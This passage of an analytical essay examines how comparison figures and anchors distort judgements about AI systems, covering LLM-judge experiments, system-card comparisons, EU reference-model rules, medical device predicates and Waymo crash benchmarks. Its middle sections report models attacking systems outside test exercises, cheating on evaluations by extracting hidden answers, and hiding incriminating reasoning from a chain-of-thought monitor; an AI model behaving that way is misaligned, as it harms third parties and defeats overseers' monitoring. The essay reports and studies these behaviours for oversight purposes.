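| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Total change in score | Weight on the earlier score |
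|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Ignore earlier scores | −0.46 | about 0 |
| Analyse each criterion step by step | −0.63 | 0.51 |

The warning removed the difference between high and low earlier scores but left the general drop. Testing the warning only by comparing two anchors would make it look as if it had solved the problem. Step-by-step analysis made both effects larger. Neither result is a reliable guide to other cases, because the experiment used only one text and one model.

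Using the earlier score may have been reasonable, since the models had no way of knowing that it was random, and a genuine score can be useful evidence. But the score was presented as a rating of an earlier draft, and the judge had the current text to evaluate. A second judgement that depends on the first is also a poor check on it, just as a valuation based on the asking price is a poor check on that price.

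Kapetanovic and colleagues also used real data from a system that classifies messaging campaigns. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of the system's errors when it didn't see the original wrong label, and 11.3 percent when it did. In a second set of cases, seeing a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. A warning worked better here, with accuracy at 74.4 percent whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the wrong label.

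Every label in these tests was wrong, so the tests measure only the harm from following bad labels. The original system was right about half the time, and following it in those cases might have helped GPT-4.1. The experimenters would have to show GPT-4.1 all of the original labels to find the overall effect.

### Newer models and real marks

None of the eight judges is among the newest models, and results from older models vary. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found mostly positive anchoring in six open models, including Llama 2, but its strength differed widely. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that no remedy eliminated anchoring and that reasoning reduced it most. GPT-4.1's worse result with step-by-step instructions doesn't necessarily contradict this, since a model trained to reason may behave differently from one merely told to reason.

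Greater ability doesn't seem to guarantee resistance to anchoring. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (October 2026) tested an AI decision model called Jev on nine puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and Jev answered each one correctly 500 times out of 500. The experimenters then adapted the German sentencing experiment, giving Jev a shoplifting case preceded by the total of two dice. Its decisions still shifted in the same direction as those of the human participants. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews work from the same year that found that models with low confidence remained susceptible even when their answers were accurate, while models that were confidently wrong could resist an anchor.

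Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how the tests were designed. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different instructions, anchors, questions and rules for handling outliers to get 2,430 versions of one anchoring test. The aim was to show that researchers can reach different conclusions about the same models by choosing different versions. A developer who wants to report that a model resists anchoring could quote only a true result that supports this, which would itself be selective quotation.

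Most of these anchors were arbitrary, but an experiment on marking physics essays, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), used real marks. With only a mark scheme, the AI gave an average mark of 53.6, compared with 66.3 from human markers. The experimenters then added five essays with their real marks, and the AI's average rose to 64.0. These essays were a representative selection, taken from the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the human marks.

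The real marks brought the AI's average much closer to the human one, but also reduced the standard deviation of its marks from 9.8 to 4.3, below the human markers' 6.1. According to the paper, an AI can match the average and spread by learning which marks are usual, without getting better at telling good essays from bad. Giving every essay 66 would match the human average almost perfectly. Five genuine essays from the top of the range would presumably have raised the marks further, but the experimenters didn't try this.

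Leaving out an irrelevant score is the safest remedy, but an overseer can't just leave out a useful comparison. Unlike a judge who has already seen the guideline range, a copy of a language model that hasn't been shown the comparison can score the work without being influenced by it. A program can then combine the two numbers using a weight the overseer chose in advance, though this won't correct a selection error.

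### When a model chooses the facts

An AI can also select the figures. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested how 12 versions of language models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4, presented true facts to someone facing a decision. Each of 160 invented scenarios had three favourable and three unfavourable facts. For each one, the models wrote a neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as enrolling more families in an insurance plan.

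The models rarely left anything out. When given a goal, they included 98.9 percent of the favourable facts and 98.5 percent of the unfavourable ones, compared with 99.3 and 99.6 percent without one. The goal affected the order and wording of the facts more than which facts they included. They put favourable facts before unfavourable ones more often with a goal, by about 11 percentage points if ties count as half. One summary described a family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900", which makes the correct figure sound small.

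Giannouris and colleagues then had two people compare pairs of summaries without knowing which one was written with a goal. For the 25 pairs with the most measured distortion, they picked the summary written with a goal as giving a more favourable impression than the facts justified in 56 percent of their judgements. For the 25 pairs with the least, they did so in 14 percent.

Six short facts fit easily into a summary, so the models had little need to omit any. A model answering in one sentence from forty test results must leave most of them out, and which ones it includes could matter much more. Only about a fifth of the facts contained numbers, and nobody made a numerical estimate after reading them.

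*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports a stronger effect of true statements. When the experimenters restricted a model to true statements, it didn't argue for the conspiracy in about 15 percent of conversations. In the rest, it kept 64 percent of its usual effect on people's beliefs. The paper suggests it did so by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context. But the model also chose its arguments and wording, so the choice of facts may account for only part of the effect. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of numbers either.

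None of these experiments isolates the effect of a model choosing which true number to quote. To do so, an experimenter could give a model twenty true error rates from earlier systems and ask it to pick one to show a person who has to estimate the error rate of a new system. The model's goal would be to get the new system approved in some cases and refused in others, and in the rest it would have no goal. The person would see the chosen rate in a fixed sentence, so that the model couldn't also influence them through its wording.

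The difference between the rates the model chose and the average of all twenty would show how selectively it quotes. Measuring the effect of this selection on people would require the comparison groups described earlier for human speakers. The model with no goal is also worth testing, because it might pick striking figures to be helpful, and readers would have even less reason to suspect those.

Such an experiment needn't be large. If people give the quoted rate a weight of 0.3, a model that always quotes the highest of the twenty will raise their estimates by an average of 0.56 standard deviations (0.3 × 1.87) compared with a model that picks at random. If their estimates vary about as much as the figures do, roughly 50 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The experimenter should use several sets of figures so the result doesn't depend on one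 unusual set.

Another group could test a warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a general warning that language models may present information selectively, and a specific one that also named the side the AI was arguing for. A reader given the specific warning knows which way to adjust, but not how far.

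## Comparison models in decisions about AI safety

When a company releases a new AI model, it often publishes the model's safety test results in a document called a system card. A result such as "broke a rule in 3 percent of tasks" means little on its own, so the company usually reports the same test for a comparison model, most often its own previous one. The company can choose among several true comparisons, just as a board can choose which companies to compare its chief executive's pay with.

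### The same model beside different comparisons

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly compares the new model, Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. OpenAI describes Astra as "better aligned", which roughly means more likely to do what people intend. In one set of tests, the models worked in office software with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes easy. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model did something harmful that nobody wanted, under the default settings for users. (The rates for single kinds of harm can exceed the overall rate, presumably because they cover only the tasks that tested for that kind.)

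| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 3.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 4.3% | 7.4% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| Data leaks | 4.5% | 8.8% | 4.6% | 8.5% |

Astra leaked data about half as often as Sol but almost exactly as often as Terra. Sol is the obvious comparison because Astra replaced it, but Sol also did worst of the three older models in every row of the table. OpenAI published the results for all four models in the system card, but someone who reads only "half as many data leaks as its predecessor" can't compare Astra with the other two.

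Astra does worse than Sol on some safety tests and better on others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran both through simulated security exercises before Astra's release. It switched off the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI had given models very hard or impossible tasks to test whether they would attack systems outside the task. Sol did so 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did.

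An overseer who saw only one of these results could reach very different conclusions:

| Result for Astra | Comparison | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (OpenAI's test) | Sol, 55.4% | The new model has fixed a serious problem |
| 29.2% (AISI) | Sol, 6.3% | The problem is more than four times as bad |
| 29.2% (AISI) | GPT-5.5, 0% | The problem is new |
| 0.4% (AISI, with internet access explicitly forbidden) | None | The problem is rare if instructions are clear |

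The last result comes from the system card, which reports 2 attacks in 500 runs with the clearer instructions and 60 in 499 without them. AISI cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, so AISI's percentages are not forecasts of what Astra would do on real networks.

*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the unfavourable independent findings. The announcement did include the finding that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" and Astra 0 percent. The criticism is fair for the 60 attacks in 499 runs, which OpenAI had reported in the system card. But the system card has no figure for Sol on AISI's test, and AISI published its comparison more than three weeks after the launch, so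 OpenAI may not have had the 6.3 percent figure to quote.

### What a percentage reduction leaves out

OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a reduction of 53 percent. The difference is too large to be chance. However, this is a reduction per task, and the total harm also depends on how much people use the model. If people gave Astra more than 2.15 times as many tasks as they had given Sol, the number of flags would go up.

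Some of the reduction may also come from the way OpenAI measured it. The monitor judged each model by its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Better behaviour and less visible misbehaviour would both lower the count, so the 53 percent reduction could reflect either or both. The system card discusses this loss of visibility at length, but people can easily miss that discussion when they see only the percentage quoted.

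Some of the tests also favour newer models. OpenAI built several from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and another from prompts that attacking programs had written to get past earlier models. Suppose two models each mishandle 10 percent of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a developer gives the new model 100 prompts that the old one mishandled, the new model will mishandle only about 10. It will look far safer than the old one, although the reverse test would make the old one look just as good. OpenAI says the low scores of older models on the attack prompts are "expected" for this reason. Half of those prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, which helps show that Astra didn't merely learn to recognise one attacker's prompts. But the prompts still put any model they were written to defeat at a disadvantage.

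Rival models give a writer more comparisons to choose from. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of its runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, Sol in 12.6 percent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent and its Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. Sol cheated 11 percent less often than GPT-5.4, 11 percent more often than GPT-5.5 and 62 percent more often than Mythos Preview. AISI ran GPT-5.4 475 times. If it ran the others about as often, chance could easily explain the differences between Sol and the older OpenAI models, but probably not the difference between Sol and Mythos Preview.

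Sol did better when compared with a later Anthropic model. After a security incident during its own testing, AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 cases of AI agents acting outside the limits of the test. OpenAI noted that only two of the cases involved its model and that the rest involved "models from another lab". Counting runs instead of cases also favors Sol, since one of its 35 runs included such a case, compared with nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. The other 44 runs, presumably with other models, had no cases. Compared with those runs, Sol no longer looks better, although one bad run in 35 is too little evidence to call it worse.

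### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete in 50% of attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

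| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. An overseer who heard only the 11.3-hour figure might see no reason for new safeguards, and one who heard only the 270-hour figure might want to stop the release. The Decoder gives Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as at least 16 hours. Sol's is below that by METR's usual method and far above it if cheating counts as success. But the usual method doesn't clearly place Sol below Mythos Preview,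 because its confidence interval runs up to 40 hours.

The choice of success rate also affects the comparison, even when nobody disputes the scoring. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. Someone who wanted to exaggerate Sol's improvement could compare its 11.3 hours at 50 percent success with the 27 minutes and report a 25-fold increase. Using the 50 percent figure for both models gives an increase of about 2.3-fold, though this comparison still mixes two versions of METR's tasks.

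METR instead based its judgement of risk on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It concluded from these that Sol was not "significantly beyond the state-of-the-art" in software and research tasks. It therefore didn't think that Sol could fully automate AI research or reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.

This argument uses a comparison with existing models to decide whether a new one has crossed a fixed limit. It works if existing models are well below the limit, which was probably the case here. But it can't be repeated indefinitely, because a series of models that are each only slightly beyond the last will eventually cross the limit without any of them being far beyond the state of the art.

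### When a comparison reduces a developer's duties

In the European Union, a comparison can officially exempt a developer from some checks, whereas in the examples so far it could only influence an overseer. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they comply with the safety rules of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models.

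A developer that signs the code must define levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This test doesn't depend on how the model compares with others. However, if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a given risk, the developer doesn't have to have independent evaluators test for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study it after release.

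The developer chooses the reference model, within three limits:

- The reference must have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or have completed a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. In the second case, the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, must also have received the report.
- The developer must have enough information about the reference. The code assumes this for the developer's own models. For a rival's model, the developer would need everything necessary for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
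- There must be no other good reason to think the reference's risks unacceptable.

The new model must then score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities. It must also raise no materially different risk scenarios and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The developer must justify these conclusions in its report to the AI Office.

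These conditions exclude most of the models people worry about, since a model more capable than anything before it will score higher than any reference. The provision is mainly useful for smaller or cheaper models. But it allows developers to disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially increase the risk, so each new model could be slightly more dangerous than its reference.

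That room can accumulate only if a model that qualified as similarly safe can serve as the next reference. The code doesn't directly state whether it can, but it requires newer reference models to have completed the full assessment, and elsewhere it describes similarly safe models as exempted from parts of it. Read most naturally, this means that such a model can't become a reference until the developer has completed the missing parts. A developer can still build a chain of references, but each one has to pass the absolute test. If a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

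The weakest point is the exception for models that were on the market before July 2025, which can serve as references without a full assessment under the code. These models may well be safe, and a year or more of public use is some evidence of that, but only about harms that people noticed. The code's third condition excludes a model only if somebody has found a reason to doubt its safety.

A separate provision exempts a model from the code's security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free. The developer can't choose a flattering standard, since the standard is always the most capable model available for download. But it rises whenever somebody releases a more capable one, and nobody has to decide that the new level is acceptable.

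Elsewhere the code offers some protection against selective quotation. It requires developers to report all evaluation results relevant to the risks, including comparisons between versions of the model, and at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test. Five examples are a small sample, but random selection prevents developers from picking only the most favorable ones.

### Clauses about what rivals do

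Companies' safety frameworks also refer to other developers, though usually to their safeguards rather than their test scores. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, say publicly that it is making the adjustment, and judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

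Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to a danger a rival had already created. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, Semafor reported that it had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

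The companies both write these clauses and decide when they apply. Under the EU code, a developer at least has to send its justification to a regulator. OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of the three, because OpenAI has to consider the total risk as well as a rival's carelessness. Still, being "more protective than the rival" is a weak requirement if the rival has almost no safeguards.

A company can keep a fixed threshold alongside such a clause. *Path to Astra* bases its finding that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity on what the model could do, and no comparison with Sol would have changed that finding. The clause about rivals could affect only the safeguards that follow from it.

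### Small steps that add up

Suppose a regulator approves any model that is at most 20 percent riskier than the last approved one. The first model causes a serious incident in 1 of every 1,000 large projects (all figures are invented). After *n* further models, each as risky as the rule allows:

risk = original risk × 1.2ⁿ

| Further models approved | Incidents per 1,000 projects | Increase over the last model |
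|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 20% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 20% |
| 7 | 3.6 | 20% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 20% |

Every application truthfully reports that the model is at most 20 percent riskier than one already approved. If the regulator had started with a fixed limit of 3 incidents per 1,000 projects, it would have refused the seventh. If it had compared every model with the original, it would never have approved one above 1.2 incidents per 1,000. But an old comparison model becomes less useful as people use newer models for tasks it couldn't attempt.

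Forbidding any increase wouldn't fully solve this, because a test can miss small increases. Suppose the old model breaks a rule in 3 percent of runs and the new one in 3.6 percent, again a 20 percent increase. With 500 runs of each model, a standard statistical test would miss the difference more than nine times out of ten. The regulator would need about 14,000 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Researchers who test new drugs against existing ones call this problem "biocreep," because each drug can be slightly worse than the last without any trial showing it.

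A test can also be too easy to reveal a difference. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, could take over a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore an enormous advance compared with Sol but no advance over GPT-6 Astra, at least if success is the only measure.

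Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra. The test overstated what either model could do against a real company, since AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a head start. But those conditions don't explain the difference in cost. A rule based only on success rates would treat the two models as equal. The EU code might not, because it also requires developers to consider any known difference that could materially increase the risk.

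### Medical devices and their predecessors

The United States has approved medical devices by comparison for half a century. Under the 510(k) procedure, the manufacturer of a moderate-risk device can usually sell it after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The manufacturer proposes the predicate, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the two are equivalent. Once the FDA clears the new device, other manufacturers can use it as a predicate. Devices sold before the 1976 law can also be predicates, much like AI models from before July 2025 under the EU code.

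In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the predicates of one such device in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The device was the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that the FDA had cleared without a clinical trial. Its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. The chain of predicates covered 95 devices and more than five decades, and it included early metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because of high failure rates.

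The ASR XL's ancestry shows that long chains exist and that a failed device can remain in one. It is weak evidence of how often long chains cause harm, because researchers traced it after the implant had failed. Many devices with equally long chains may work well, and treating the ASR XL as typical would be a selection error.

A more systematic study by Kadakia and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, found that devices whose predicates had been through the most serious kind of recall were about six times as likely to have such a recall themselves. The comparison rule may not have caused all the extra recalls, because some kinds of device are more dangerous than others and manufacturers often use their own earlier products as predicates. But the finding suggests that equivalence to an approved device is little reassurance if that device was faulty.

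The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the procedure in 2011 and recommended replacing it. It argued that equivalence can't establish safety when nobody has properly assessed the original devices, though it didn't claim that devices on the market were generally unsafe. The FDA has since encouraged manufacturers to use more recent predicates. That keeps the standard closer to modern medicine, but it doesn't prevent risk from rising gradually, because comparing each device with the newest one lets small increases accumulate.

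AI models could go through a long chain much faster. METR tested Sol in June 2026, OpenAI released Astra in September, and AISI reported on GPT-6.2 Astra in December. At one model every three months, ten steps would take two and a half years.

### Drift without bias, and bias without a rule

The 20 percent rule is itself at fault, so training officials to resist anchoring would make no difference. A computer program could apply the rule without error and still end up approving 6.2 times the original risk.

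Anchoring can affect an overseer who has no such rule. Suppose she thinks an error rate of 2 percent is acceptable and has to decide about a new model with an undisputed rate of 3 percent. If the developer tells her that the previous model had a rate of 6 percent, and she gives that figure a weight of 0.3, her threshold rises to 3.2 percent and she approves the model. If she hears instead about a rival with a rate of 1 percent, her threshold falls to 1.7 percent and she refuses. Here the comparison figure changes the error rate she will accept, whereas in the earlier examples it distorted an estimate of the new system's error rate.

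It is sometimes reasonable to let the old model's record affect the threshold. If millions of people used a model with a 6 percent error rate and little harm followed, a 2 percent threshold may have been too strict. However, the overseer would need to know how much harm followed, and she can't learn that from the error rate alone.

There is good evidence that developers and critics can choose among several true comparisons, but the system cards and test results in this section don't show that any of these comparisons has changed an overseer's decision. The closest evidence is probably the experiments in which mentioning a legal cap on damages raised judges' awards. But those judges were setting an amount rather than deciding whether to approve a product, and AI overseers may have more technical evidence of their own.

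Experimenters could test for anchoring directly by giving officials the same results for a new model, varying only the comparison model, and telling everyone that the decision should depend on a fixed standard. If approvals still varied with the comparison, that would be anchoring. If officials were instead told to apply the 20 percent rule, the same result would show only that they were following instructions.

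An overseer can protect herself against anchoring by writing down the acceptable rate before she sees any comparison model, as judges could do before they see a guideline range. This doesn't help when a rule makes the latest model the standard. The regulator would then have to compare new models with a fixed reference or add an absolute limit. It could need both remedies, because officials who set the limit after years of watching risks rise may anchor on those risks and set it too high.

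### The case for comparing

The best argument for using comparisons is that a decision about a release can only change the risk that the release adds:

added risk = risk if the model is released − risk if it isn't

An absolute risk limit applied to one model at a time doesn't account for the risk from models already available or for the new model's benefits to defenders. Suppose criminals can already use a downloadable model that gives them a 5 percent chance of carrying out some attack each year, and a new model would raise this to 6 percent. An overseer with an absolute limit of 3 percent would refuse the new model, but her refusal would prevent only 1 percentage point of risk, since nobody can recall the model that criminals already have. If the new model would also help defenders a lot, refusing it might do more harm than good.

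The argument is strongest for misuse, because a criminal who can't get one model may use another. It is much weaker for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. If an AI agent attacks systems outside its task in 1 percent of projects, releasing a second agent with the same rate leads to more attacks, unless people use it instead of the first. Sol's 6.3 percent in AISI's simulations is therefore no reason to accept the same rate from a new model, except for work that Sol would otherwise have done.

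Even for misuse, a release has to be compared with what would happen without it. A company can withdraw an existing model that runs only on its own computers, or put stronger filters on it, so treating that model's risk as unavoidable understates the risk the next one adds. The comparison should also include safeguards, since a model anyone can use without restrictions may add more risk than a more capable one behind good filters.

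Added risk is also misleading when several companies make the same argument. Suppose each of five companies delays a dangerous model only as long as the other four do. If one releases its model, each of the others can correctly say that its own release would add little risk. But if all five expect a rival to go first, each can use that expectation to justify its own release, and their own decisions create the danger they all describe as unavoidable. OpenAI's requirement to confirm that the risk has actually changed partly guards against this, because a forecast of what a rival will do shouldn't be enough to meet it.

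An overseer can judge both the added risk and the total risk if she keeps them separate. She can use the added risk to decide whether refusing one release would achieve anything, and the total to decide whether the situation has become unacceptable. If it has, she may need to restrict older models too, including the comparison model.

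## Past error rates and human performance as the standard for AI

When an AI system takes over work that people used to do, an overseer can compare it with those people instead of with an older model. Human performance is a steadier standard because it doesn't drop each time a regulator approves slightly riskier software. But measured human error rates vary with which people researchers count, what they treat as an error and how long they watch, so both developers and critics can choose which rate to quote.

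Driverless cars are the best documented case. Police have recorded crashes by human drivers for decades, and since 2021 American companies have had to report crashes involving their automated vehicles to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

### Waymo against several kinds of driver

Waymo runs taxis with no human driver in several American cities. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77.

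The main independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) covered about 50 million Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. They read the report of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They then compared Waymo's rate of such incidents with police records from the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

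Other researchers have counted insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which used one benchmark for all drivers and another for drivers of newer cars. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as the benchmark.

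| Human benchmark | What counts | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers in the same urban areas | Police-reported crashes | 68% lower |
| All drivers in the same urban areas | Police-reported crashes with an injury | 81% lower |
| All drivers, weighted towards the places Waymo drives | Injury crashes, including an estimate of unreported ones | 82% lower |
| The same drivers | Injury crashes, without that estimate | About 74% lower |
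| The same drivers | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% lower |
| All insured drivers | Claims for property damage / injury | 88% / 92% lower |
| Drivers of newer cars | Claims for property damage / injury | 86% / 90% lower |
| Ride-hail drivers in San Francisco | Reported crashes | About the same |
| All drivers in the same urban areas | Every Waymo incident, but only police-reported human crashes | About 83% higher |

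The last row reverses the result and makes Waymo look worse than human drivers, using only true numbers. Waymo reported 372 relevant incidents in those 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, while human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million. But the Waymo figure includes minor scrapes that the human figure leaves out. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, and Teoh and colleagues thought only 64 of the 372 incidents were, or might have been, worth reporting to the police.

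The ride-hail comparison may have a similar problem. Waymo's researchers dispute it because the two groups report crashes differently. Professional drivers working the same streets would be a natural comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo says nobody publishes crash and mileage data good enough to build such a benchmark across a wide range of outcomes.

### Which adjustments have good reasons

Police records miss many human crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction shrinks to 74 percent. The adjustment is reasonable, because a company under federal orders reports nearly all its injury crashes. But it applies a national estimate to a few cities, and Waymo concedes that under-reporting may vary between places. The estimate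 for property damage is even less reliable. Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60 percent in one passage and 69.7 percent in another, citing the same study both times, though its headline figures don't depend on this estimate.

Location matters even more. Waymo's customers mostly travel in dense areas, where human drivers crash more often, so Waymo gives those areas more weight in its benchmark. This is easier to defend than a comparison with the national average. The mileage data are yearly averages, however, so Waymo can't also adjust for the time of day. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human ones. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, when crashes are more common, the benchmark understates how often humans would crash in the same conditions. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes were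 on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. If its cars keep to slower roads, the comparison may make Waymo look safer than it is, at least for severe injuries.

San Francisco shows how far apart two careful benchmarks can be. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of 3.6 has to come from the area, the weighting towards busy streets, the period and other differences in method. The two sources also disagree about Waymo's own rate, because they cover different years and Waymo counts minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues thought nobody would have reported. Anyone who mixes the sources can get four reductions:

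| | Human rate of 1.27 (Teoh and colleagues) | Human rate of 6.71 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo rate of 0.31 (Teoh and colleagues) | 76% lower | 95% lower |
| Waymo rate of 0.67 (Waymo) | 47% lower | 90% lower |

Of the four percentages, only 76 and 90 use the same definition for both sides of the comparison. The other two use a strict count for one side and a generous count for the other. Across all cities, the two sources give nearly the same figure, 81 and 82 percent, although their human rates differ by a factor of 2.5. A reader can therefore learn more by checking whether both sides use the same definition than by arguing about which definition is best.

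Empty cars also complicate the comparison. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt, but about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crash severity using driverless cars from all companies that file reports. Above a minimum severity, someone was hurt in 28 percent of crashes involving driverless cars and 66 percent of crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. This calculation can't correct for the routes and times of trips, which may differ between cars with passengers and empty ones.

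Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also 82 percent below the benchmark. This makes it unlikely that empty seats explain most of the reduction in injury crashes. The overseer should adjust for empty seats if she wants to know whether the software drives better than a person, but not if she wants to know how many people get hurt, since an empty car exposes fewer people to injury.

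Waymo's safety advantage shrinks if crashes are counted per mile with a passenger, because its cars also drive empty. If half of Waymo's miles were empty (an invented share), its injury crash rate would be 1.34 per million miles with a passenger, which is 64 percent below the human benchmark instead of 82 percent. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 percent more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. It also objects that crash counts leave out blocked bike lanes and delayed ambulances, and that public transport is much safer than any car.

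Waymo's service could increase crashes overall even if it raised total driving by less than 80 percent, contrary to the company's claim. At 18 percent of the human rate, 100 Waymo miles involve as many injury crashes as 18 miles of human driving. Injury crashes therefore go up if fewer than 18 of those 100 miles replace human driving and the rest are empty or carry people who would have taken the bus. A net increase still seems unlikely, because many passengers would otherwise have gone by car.

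### Average drivers and careful ones

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, texting or racing. Teoh and colleagues say that beating this average doesn't make a driverless car "safe", and that comparing it with how well a human *could* drive is equally legitimate research. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. In its own tests, it also uses an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the hazard. It can't calculate a crash rate for that driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

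The choice of baseline could easily decide a closer case. Suppose sober, attentive drivers account for 90 percent of miles but only half of crashes. Their crash rate is then about 56 percent of the average, so a car that crashes 30 percent less often than the average driver crashes 26 percent more often than a careful one. Using accurate figures, a regulator could approve the car because it improves on the status quo or refuse it because a careful person would do better.

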